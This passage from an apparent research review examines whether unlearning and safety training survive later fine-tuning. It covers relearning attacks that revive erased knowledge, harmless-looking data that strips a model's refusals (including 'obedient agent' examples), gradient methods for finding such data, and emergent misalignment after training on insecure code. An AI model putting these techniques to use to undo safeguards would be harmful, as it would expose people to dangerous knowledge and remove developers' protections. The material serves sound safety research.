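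Hu and colleagues checked that the relearning text didn't contain the answers, but text can help a model guess an answer without stating it. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to rule this out. They split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, trained the model to forget both, retrained it on one and tested it on the other. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their dates. Learning the year of one event gives a model almost no information about the year of another, so if accuracy jumps on the events left out of retraining, their dates were probably still in the weights.

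The models recovered at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on knowledge from the original pretraining with every method tested, as long as the unlearning had left their other abilities largely intact.

### Hidden or newly learned?

Even independent facts leave some room for doubt. Retraining a model on half of a quiz also teaches it what the quiz looks like, and some multiple-choice questions have wrong options that a practised test-taker can spot. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some relearning tests add so much new information that they re-teach the model what they are meant to detect. The paper also reports that results varied a lot between tasks, and it recommends adding as little information as possible during testing.

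That helps, but it is cleaner to train a model that never had the knowledge on the same data. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions about a small town's history correctly. Unlearning lowers this to 30%, and training on the town's tourist brochure then raises it to 55%. Unlearning appears to have hidden, rather than removed, the knowledge behind 25 of the 40 lost points. The table gives two possible results for a model that had never read about the town.

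| | Before the brochure | After the brochure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Never-exposed model, case A | 28% | 50% | 22 points |
| Never-exposed model, case B | 28% | 31% | 3 points |

In case A, the brochure teaches nearly everything that the unlearned model seemed to remember. Only 3 points are left to explain by hidden knowledge, and the unlearning may have worked well. In case B, 22 points need another explanation, and the unlearning mostly failed. The unlearned model's own scores are identical in the two cases, so no amount of further testing on that model alone could separate them. The calculation is

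$$\text{hidden} = (\text{gain of the unlearned model}) - (\text{gain of the never-exposed model}).$$

Experimenters should run this comparison at several amounts of training, because with enough brochures both models reach the top score. If the previously exposed model reaches it with less training than the never-exposed model, it shows savings.

The subtraction is also valid only if unlearning did no other damage to the model. Gradient ascent can damage a model so badly that *any* text helps it recover general language ability, a gain that an undamaged counterpart would not show. Experimenters can detect this by also testing the damaged model on knowledge that nobody tried to remove.

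### Same sentences, different subject

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the never-exposed comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Their main finding was that text with the same sentence structure revived forgotten knowledge far more effectively than text on the same topic, which had seemed the obvious best choice.

They made a Llama model forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that typically give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. They then retrained the unlearned model on one of two kinds of data. The same-topic data contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and often included their names. The same-form data contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The table shows the share of forgotten names that came back in one set of runs.

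| Training steps | Same topic | Same form | Never-exposed model, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The last column shows that the unlearned model still held the missing names, rather than learning them from the later fine-tuning. The never-exposed model had learned only about the other 190 authors, and neither dataset ever led it to produce one of those names. There seem to have been only about ten target questions, so 0.8 probably means eight names, but a difference of eight to zero is unlikely to be chance. The pattern also held for three unlearning methods and for a second, smaller model.

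This happens because the unlearning suppressed the opening words of the answers, while the model kept the names. All the target answers open in much the same way, with words like "The full name of the author is". When a method lowers the probability of ten such answers, it suppresses the shared opening ten times and each name only once. Yoon and colleagues checked this by writing the opening words for the unlearned model and letting it continue. It gave the forgotten name in about 90% of cases, without any retraining.

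Training on other authors' names restores the opening, and the model then produces the old names again. The team also compared gradients, as the gradient rule from research on forgetting would suggest. On the unlearned model, the gradient of the forgotten answers was much closer in direction to the gradient of the same-form data than to that of the same-topic data.

If this is right, an easy improvement would be to reword the questions before unlearning so that they no longer share a pattern. With reworded questions, supplying the opening brought back 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. After 50 unlearning steps, training on same-form data didn't bring them back either. Unlearning with reworded questions also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to remember. However, the relearning data kept the old wording, so it no longer matched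 the questions used for unlearning, which made the test easier to pass.

In this study, ordinary unlearning withstood fine-tuning on same-topic text but not on same-form text. Methods that teach a model to refuse or to say it doesn't know did worse than methods that target the knowledge itself. Nearly all the names returned within a few training steps.

#### Why topic had seemed to matter

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded that topic was decisive. It compared closely related text, loosely related text and "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin used as filler. But the datasets differed in size and each model trained on its dataset once, so models given more closely related text often trained for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, filler revived about as much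 of the unlearned material as passages about Harry Potter did.

This is the purest form of the unrelated-text control, and it shows how an unmatched dose can produce a false conclusion about content. The new scores also have flaws. The team recorded the best result at any step, which favours datasets whose scores fluctuate. They also measured overlap with the original model's answers, and a model that has merely stopped writing gibberish will share more words with those answers even if it knows nothing about Harry Potter.

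In another experiment, an unlearned model was trained on trivia about other stories, with questions like "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" It then answered Harry Potter questions about as well as before the unlearning, and sometimes better. The better scores are a reason for caution, because trivia practice may have taught the model to give the kind of short answer that the grader scored highly. That could also have happened to a model that had never unlearned anything. The experiment did not include a model that had never been exposed to Harry Potter, and one would be hard to find.

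Shared form may also explain one of Deeb and Roger's odder results. Yoon and colleagues report that, in Deeb and Roger's experiments, training on subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of the business questions in the MMLU exam. Chemistry has little to do with business, but the questions in both subjects come from the same exam and have the same layout.

### Forgotten, kept and unrelated data in equal amounts

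Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, matched the amounts from the start. They ran 100 consecutive unlearning requests on the model Yi-6B, using gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code, and its accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained copies of the model on the forgotten text, on kept text of the same kind, or on unrelated general text. Each column shows accuracy on the forgotten text.

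| Retraining data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forgotten text | Kept text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

In the bottom row, training on unrelated text brought back five-sixths of the lost accuracy. The model's accuracy had fallen to zero because unlearning had broken the model as a whole, not just its memory of some abstracts. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on kept text fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems. Training on any readable text will help such a model produce language again, and a model that can produce language will predict a fair part of any abstract, even one it has never seen. Without a comparison model that was never exposed to these abstracts, we can't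 tell how much of the 65.7% is memory of them.

The top row is better evidence of hidden knowledge. Training on a tenth of the forgotten text restored 67% accuracy, while training on the same amount of kept text did nothing. General repair can't explain that difference, because both kinds of text should repair a broken model about equally well. Some of the gain could be new learning, since the model was trained on part of the text used to test it.

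The same team tested a gentler unlearning method on two other models. This method also trains on the retain set and concentrates its changes on the most relevant weights. The models still worked after unlearning, and training on unrelated text restored much less of what they had unlearned.

| Model | Text | Original | After unlearning | After unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Forgotten | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
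| Qwen3-8B | Kept | 63.0% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Forgotten | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Kept | 63.5% | 53.5% | 56.2% |

By the persistence formula, 84% of the effect remained in Qwen and 79% in Llama. The small recovery was partly general, because accuracy on kept text also rose by almost 3 points in each model. In the collapsed Yi model, only 17% of the effect remained. Across the study, the effect survived best where the unlearning did the least damage.

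At the other extreme, Xu and colleagues found forgetting that retraining could not reverse. With a learning rate five times as high, retraining Yi on the whole forget set left its accuracy at about 2%. But its score on a commonsense test had also dropped from 73% to about 20%, no better than guessing among five options, so it would be misleading to call this persistent unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* describes the same trade-off, in which existing methods either leave knowledge that a user can recover by emphasizing the right keywords in a prompt, or damage much of the model.

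### Models that never learned

If hidden knowledge is the problem, a developer could keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They removed documents containing suspicious terms, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as an unfiltered one and did about as well on general tests. They scored far lower on the biology questions in WMDP, and close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Because the amount of training was equal, the difference must come from what the documents contained.

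The team then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for up to about 12,000 steps. This is the closest thing to an unrelated-text test in the unlearning literature. It also matters in practice because, as *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) notes, tests that retrain a model on harmful data assume the attacker already has some, whereas anyone can download ordinary web text.

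Fine-tuning on WikiText quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations whenever they resemble the unwanted subject. The same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models, so the effect of filtering persisted. The filtered models are nearly the same as the circuit-broken one, except that they were never exposed to the subject. Since they learned nothing about the biology questions from WikiText, the circuit-broken model must have recovered old knowledge, although the experiment wasn't mainly designed to test this.

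The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on biology papers much better than the alternatives did. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for tendencies such as toxicity. They suspect that filtering can remove a fact because few documents contain it, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering would be a poor way to prevent the broad misalignment discussed earlier.

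#### New methods for trained models

Most developers already have a trained model and can't start again. The methods proposed for them in 2026 vary widely in how well their effects last. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes a model forget everything outside one chosen domain. Fine-tuning on only 400 Alpaca examples then raised the success rate of attacks on the model to about 40%, and *Exclusive Unlearning* recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune again. Alpaca isn't unrelated text for this method, though, because everyday questions and answers are part of what the method removes. Training on Alpaca therefore directly reverses at least part of the effect.

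Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, have a theory of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. When a model processes the forget set, its activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Standard methods make most of their changes along those directions, and relearning restores them first. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses is about

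$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3%. The shared opening in the TOFU answers is plausibly an example of a dominant direction, which would make this a more general version of what Yoon and colleagues found.

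Xiao and colleagues' remedy, MCU, removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split, retraining on 80% of the forget set and testing on the other 20%. The table gives the share of the unlearning effect that remained after retraining, calculated from the paper's scores. "MLP Breaking" is the basic unlearning method, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient instead of the loss.

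| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 6% | 15% | 41% |
| With MCU | 18% | 19% | 48% |
| With CIR | 55% | 82% | 81% |
| With both | 82% | 91% | 88% |

The combination of CIR and MCU holds up on all three subjects, under a harsher test than training on unrelated text. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU adds little by itself but a useful amount when combined with CIR, especially in cybersecurity.

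The team included a control much like Ilharco's random vector, removing 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was 37.6% with the random directions removed, about the same as with CIR alone, and 31.6% with the dominant directions removed. So the choice of directions matters, although the 6-point gain is modest.

The size of the rebound exaggerates the difference. With random directions removed, the model scored only 19.9% before relearning, on four-option questions where guessing would score about 25%. If this shortfall isn't noise, part of the rebound was just a return to the guessing rate, and the unlearned model must still have had some way to distinguish correct answers in order to avoid them.

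## Safety loss after fine-tuning: harmful data or any data

Fine-tuning can remove safety training just as it can remove a planted fault. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model needs to know whether harmless data can damage the model's safety as much as harmful data does. Harmless data can make a model noticeably worse at refusing harmful requests, but it rarely causes emergent misalignment.

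### Refusals after harmful and harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on harmful data and on harmless data. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got the worst grade.

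| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Dolly, like Alpaca, is a collection of everyday requests and answers. The "obedient agent" examples contain nothing harmful either, but they give the model a new name, Absolutely Obedient Agent, and train it to begin its answers with a promise to obey. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

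If we treat Alpaca as the unrelated-text control, the generic effect of fine-tuning accounts for 15.8 of the 79.7 points that Llama-2 lost to 100 harmful examples, or about a fifth. For GPT-3.5, it accounts for 26.3 of 90 points. Harmful data therefore has a specific effect beyond the generic one. Unequal training strengthens this result for Llama-2, which took 50 steps on the harmful examples and roughly 390 on Alpaca. Even at two-fifths of the learning rate, the Alpaca training could move each weight about three times as far.

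Most of the safety training seems to have persisted through Alpaca too. Calculating persistence requires the rate at which the models fulfilled harmful requests before safety training, which the team didn't measure. More than half of the effect remained if, without safety training, Llama-2 would have fulfilled at least 32% of the requests and GPT-3.5 at least 58%. They probably would have, since both fulfilled 80% or more after training on 100 harmful examples. Even so, a customer who had done nothing wrong could end up with a model that fulfilled almost a third of harmful requests.

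Qi and colleagues suggest two causes for the damage from harmless data. The model may have forgotten its safety training, or the new data may have taught it to put helpfulness first. In Alpaca and Dolly, the assistant nearly always does what the user asks, so training on either dataset could teach the model not to refuse. Training on raw web pages, which don't show an assistant complying with requests, would help separate the two causes.

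The prompt may also affect how much safety is lost. Qi's team used the same system prompt in training and testing. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that this is bad for safety. It recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment, which preserved much more of the models' safety. A model may learn to comply mainly in the setting where it was trained to comply, much as people in the older memory experiments forgot less of the first list when they learned the second in a different room. In that study, safety partly persists after fine-tuning, depending on the prompt.

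### Harmless data that do as much damage as harmful data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with the same number of examples (100) and the same settings in every arm, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They also searched Alpaca and Dolly for the harmless examples that would most damage the model's safety.

Their search used the gradient rule from the research on forgetting to rank each harmless example $z$ by

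$$g(z)\cdot g_{harm} - g(z)\cdot g_{safe},$$

where $g_{harm}$ is the average gradient for a few harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{safe}$ is the average for the same requests with safe answers. Ten harmful examples were enough to compute it. A second method compared the model's activations instead of its gradients. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model then fulfilled. The original model fulfilled none.

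| 100 training examples | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 65.8% |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, closest to harmful by activations | 71.0% |
| Alpaca, closest to harmful by gradient | 66.5% |
| Alpaca, furthest from harmful by gradient | 3.8% |
| Dolly, random | 8.2% |
| Dolly, closest to harmful by gradient | 53.3% |
| Dolly, furthest from harmful by gradient | 17.5% |

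With random Alpaca examples as the control, about four-fifths of the damage is specific to harmful data, close to the share in the 2023 Llama-2 results. With the worst Alpaca examples as the control, none of the damage is specific to harmful data. These examples aren't a fair unrelated-text control, because the team chose them for their resemblance to harmful data, but they do show that a person can't judge from a text's topic whether it will damage a model's safety.

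The ranking doesn't perfectly predict damage to safety. The Dolly examples it placed furthest from harmful data did more damage than random ones. When the ranking left out the term for safe answers, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked ones, and nobody has fully explained why.

The most damaging examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Random mathematics problems also did more damage than random examples from the general datasets. This is probably because the first few words of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses, and examples that begin with "1." or a calculation train the model to start answering immediately. The "obedient agent" examples train this explicitly. Similarly, models produced unlearned names again when later training restored the opening words of the answers. The team also found that gradients were more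 informative when they used only the first ten tokens of each answer.

### How much of the damage comes from the settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that researchers have blamed harmless data for damage caused by badly chosen training settings. After fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, Llama-2 answered 15.96% of harmful requests. When the team changed the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per step) and related settings, the figure fell to 4.62%. A lower learning rate could have helped only because the model learned less, so they trained for more epochs at that rate, and the model's score on an instruction-following test stayed about the same.

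They reduced the figure further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar w_t = \eta\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights after step $t$, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The average starts at the original model, whose share after $t$ steps is $\eta^t$. If $\eta$ is 0.99, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. The method needs no safety data, because it protects whatever the original model had learned.

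Training settings don't fully explain the safety loss, because one dataset caused almost none. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of instructions and answers, Llama-2 answered none of the harmful requests. With 50,000 examples, it answered 0.19% of them, against 18.46% after about the same amount of Alpaca. The ORCA models also followed instructions at least as well. ORCA resembled a public set of safety examples slightly more than Alpaca and Dolly did, but Kim and colleagues think the resemblance is too weak to explain the difference.

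All these percentages come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as unsafe if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as an apology. This method tends to exaggerate the damage. In the experiment with 100 random Alpaca examples, it gave 18.7%, whereas grading by a language model gave 13.0%.

More recent work suggests that, even with careful settings, safety persists through fine-tuning in only some models. According to *DataRx* (2026), a version of Mistral lost a great deal of safety even at a learning rate of 0.00002, the rate recommended in Llama-2's official instructions. Mistral had the weakest safety training of the models in the study, and earlier research may have underestimated the danger by focusing on models with strong safety training. Higher learning rates also gave better results on most of the new tasks, so a developer may have to give up some performance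 to keep a model safe.

A formula from Huang and colleagues gives one possible reason for Mistral's weakness. If $p$ is the probability that the model will finish its answer safely, the formula multiplies the effect of each training step by

$$p\,(1-p).$$

This factor is 0.0099 for a model that is safe 99% of the time and 0.16 for one that is safe 80% of the time. The same push would therefore change the less safe model's safety rate about sixteen times as much. The push also differs between models, and nobody has tested this explanation on Mistral.

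### Random changes to the weights

Perhaps any change to a model's weights would damage its safety. An experimenter can test this without training by adding random numbers to the weights, scaled to match the size of the change from fine-tuning.

Peng and colleagues made random changes of this kind in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). Small changes left a model about as safe as before, but beyond a certain distance its safety dropped sharply. They call the safe region around the original weights a *safety basin*. Kim and colleagues suggest, to explain their own results, that a high learning rate and small batches can push a model out of the basin. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises a related account, in which fine-tuning moves a model away from safety when the best weights for the new task lie elsewhere.

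Random changes are a weak control here too, as they were for task vectors. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on safe answers, and let $d$ be the number of weights. A small change of length $r$ that points straight along the gradient raises that loss by about $|g|\,r$. A random change of the same length typically alters it by only

$$\frac{|g|\,r}{\sqrt{d}},$$

because almost all of the change points in directions that have nothing to do with safety. For a model with 7 billion weights, $\sqrt d$ is about 84,000. Even a dataset whose gradient overlaps only slightly with safety can therefore do far more damage than noise of the same size. If fine-tuning on Alpaca hurts a model and matched noise doesn't, we learn that the direction of the change mattered, but we don't learn whether cooking recipes would have pushed in the same direction.

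*AsFT* takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and one without that training, and reports that moving along this line preserves safety, while moving at right angles to it quickly destroys safety. This seems to conflict with the safety basin, since a random change is almost exactly at right angles to any given line. Both findings can be true if the damaging changes were larger than the basin or weren't truly random. This report doesn't give a verdict on either result, because adding noise to a model's weights is different from training it.

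A model that has left the basin may still have its safety training in some form. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning leaves the overall shape of the loss on harmful content intact, and concludes that safe behaviour moves to less influential parts of the model rather than disappearing. This would fit the savings that Huang's team found when retraining models to be safe.

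### Safety that lasts in agents

Most of this research concerns refusals in chat. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies models that use tools, where refusing is often the wrong response. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

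The ordinary open models all scored poorly on safety, though Plaut had expected them to start out safe and then lose their safety. He therefore first had to train four of them to be safe. He used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one in each pair more probable. He then used the same method to train the safe models to be more helpful, on pairs where one output was more helpful, whether or not it was safer.

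He also gave the helpfulness training to models without the extra safety training, as a persistence test requires. His measure is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S\text{ then }H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ stands for safety training and $H$ for helpfulness training. If safety scores were 2.5 after $S$, 1.5 after $H$ and 2.3 after both, persistence would be 80%.

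The actual average was 84% at both training strengths tested, and individual models ranged from 64% to just over 100%. Safety therefore meets the standard for persistence. Helpfulness data isn't strictly unrelated text, but training on it probably works against safety, since safer models in the study were consistently less helpful, so this is a fairly hard test.

The result may mean that safety lasts, or that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. When Plaut reversed the order, the later safety training wiped out nearly all the gains in helpfulness, with an average persistence of 11% at one strength and 4% at the other. So the models ended up safe and rather unhelpful whichever training came last, which fits both explanations. Plaut doubts the second but hasn't ruled it out. All the training used LoRA, and none of the four models was close to the most capable ones available.

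### Controls for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a different kind of damage. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the *Nature* version of the work on insecure code. It reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The team trained further copies to find out which part of the training caused this.

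- One copy learned from *secure* code, in answer to similar requests. It controls for fine-tuning on code.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. It controls for the code itself.
- A third learned to fulfil harmful requests. It controls for the loss of refusals.

None of these copies became misaligned in the way the models trained on insecure code did, so the comparison still supports an effect specific to insecure code. The third copy fulfilled harmful requests but didn't show broad malice, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

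The teaching control is the most informative, because it keeps the answers fixed and changes only the apparent reason for them. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee pointed out that code samples often contain words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload", and asked for a control with harmless code that uses them. The teaching control partly answers this objection, because its data contain the same code, and so the same words, yet didn't misalign the model. The referee suggested instead that the teaching requests may simply provide a strong harmless context, which the experiment can't rule out.

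The team used the same approach for a dataset of number sequences. They had GPT-4o continue sequences while playing an evil character, and its answers included many numbers such as 666. They then trained a fresh GPT-4o on those answers. This second model became misaligned, most of all when the test questions resembled the training format. Training on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o, or from one told to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment on any version of the questions.

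Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o with several tests and reported all three arms. The table gives scores in per cent, where higher is better. The last two columns split the loss in the usual way.

| Test | Original | Secure code | Insecure code | Generic loss | Specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 1.4 | 23.1 |
| Truthfulness | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 | −7.5 | 19.5 |
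| General alignment | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| Ethical decisions | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 3.8 | 13.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The generic loss is small on every test. Secure code made the model more truthful, so the specific effect on the truthfulness test is larger than the total. In the bottom row, insecure code hardly affects refusals. On the eight questions from the original study, 7.5% of the insecure model's answers were misaligned, against 0.2% for the secure model. The results depend heavily on the question. The insecure model scored 32 points lower than the secure one when asked for a wish, but only 2 points lower when a user complained about a husband.

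#### Is it only lost safety training?

The same referee suspected that insecure code only undoes a model's safety training. If so, it should have nothing to undo in a *base model*, which has had no such training. In slides for a conference talk, Betley and colleagues report that when the text labeled the speakers as a user and an assistant, base models gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time after insecure code and 2.6% after secure code. When it labeled them as two users, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. The generic effect, seen in the secure-code rate, hardly changes between the formats, while the specific effect, the gap between the two rates, falls from about 56 percentage points to 4.

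This is good evidence that emergent misalignment isn't just a loss of safety training, but the rates are doubtful. The base models answered every question with code, so the team had to place the questions inside a small web application. One answer was a line of code that made a web page display "join my cult". It is hard to tell whether that counts as malice or more insecure code.

#### When good answers also misalign

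In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a control did cause misalignment. The researchers trained one model on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions asked online, and another on the least popular. Both became broadly misaligned, the one trained on unpopular answers more so, which suggests that part of the effect is specific to those answers. Human answers differ from a model's usual style, so training on them may change the model more than training on the machine-written controls in other studies.

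The same researchers found that misalignment generally grows as a model fits its training data more closely. They tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, hoping one would teach a model the advice without the broader misalignment, but none made a meaningful difference.

### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein believe that most emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models met this standard with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others met it with only one seed. By this measure, insecure code still had some effect beyond that of fine-tuning on secure code.

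The measure can't rule out that fine-tuning harmed the remaining models, because it subtracts the secure copy's score and so removes any damage that both copies share. Some models did become less aligned after training on secure code. Models that were better aligned at the start also lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, but the gap between their insecure and secure copies was no larger, which suggests they were more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

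To see when the misalignment appeared, the researchers saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. One DeepSeek model was still aligned at step 8 of 40 with either seed, when it had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs that ended in it, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI doesn't give customers mid-training copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

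Counting a copy as safe if it is "not significantly worse" is a generous standard. In one run, the last safe copy came at step 36, so only the end of the run looked misaligned, which could happen by chance. Early stopping also failed on a different dataset, which contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task, and stopping early never avoided this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. This is probably because bad advice to patients is already close to the harm that the test measures.

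In the *Nature* article, Betley and colleagues are more sceptical about early stopping. They trained copies of a Qwen model on secure or insecure code and measured them every ten steps. For about 40 steps, both datasets rapidly changed the probabilities that the model gave to misaligned answers. After that, the copies trained on insecure code continued to get worse, while those trained on secure code levelled off or improved. An experimenter who stopped at step 30 would have seen no difference between the datasets, because the early change is generic. But the copies trained on insecure code kept getting better at the coding task after that point, so stopping there would have meant losing some of the skill. The disagreement is largely about how much of a skill a developer would give up.

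### Mixing in harmless data

A developer can also try to prevent the damage by adding safe examples, in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tested this in their 2023 experiments. When they added 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 fulfilled 23.0% of harmful requests instead of 91.8%. Safe examples helped less when the fine-tuning data was Alpaca. Adding 500 lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

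Those examples teach refusal directly. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) instead tried ordinary chat on harmless subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers in four fields and mixed in 5% extra chat, about 270 examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which was 0.08% for the original model.

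| Field | Good answers | Bad answers | Bad answers and random chat | Bad answers and selected chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% | 0.58% | 0.30% |
| Law | 0.33% | 25.29% | 2.33% | 0.79% |
| Medicine | 0.00% | 19.75% | 4.42% | 1.48% |
| Security | 0.12% | 26.25% | 1.38% | 1.26% |

The first column of results shows a control trained on good answers in the same field. This training accounts for almost none of the misalignment in law, medicine and security, and for about a third in code, where the total is small. The bad answers therefore have a specific effect, which agrees with the 104 control runs in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Training on good code did cause generic damage in another form, raising the share of incoherent answers from 1.1% to 10.7%, about half the rise that insecure code caused.

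Random chat also serves as a control for the team's own method, which selects the chat. They measured how badly an aligned model and several misaligned models predict each answer, and preferred answers with a large relative gap:

$$s = \frac{L_{mis} - L_{aligned}}{L_{aligned} + \varepsilon}.$$

$L$ is the average loss on the answer, and the small number $\varepsilon$ stops answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. The highest-ranked examples included many refusals, which the team removed because they made the models less coherent. On average, selected chat removed 94% of the misalignment and random chat removed 87%. Adding any ordinary chat therefore provides nearly all the benefit, though selection also kept the answers more coherent. Each result comes from a single run, so a gap as small as the one in security could be noise.

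Chat had an advantage over a more direct defence, which penalises a model for changing its predictions. That defence also reduced misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning a harmless kind of arithmetic in which the symbols swap meanings. On one level of the task, the model got no answers right, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The mixture may hide some of the misalignment instead of preventing it. Kaczér and colleagues wanted their method not to interfere with the narrow task, and the models still gave bad answers in the field they had trained on. Like the fishing cue in *Conditional misalignment*, a mention of a hospital in a general question might therefore bring out more misalignment than the table shows.

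### Testing whether safeguards last

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning even when an attacker controls it. Anyone can download an open model and train it, so the safeguard has to hold against every training set-up that an attacker might choose. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues tested two such defences in 2024, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Both had done well in their makers' tests, but small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or a slightly different fine-tuning set-up, could break them. The safeguards still held in some set-ups.

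The results on harmless data vary just as much. In the experiment by He, Xia and Henderson, the five runs on 100 random Alpaca examples averaged 13.0% harmful answers, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Two runs could easily produce 5% and 20%. If one of those models had a safeguard and the other didn't, a researcher might credit the safeguard with the difference.

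## A standard for control conditions

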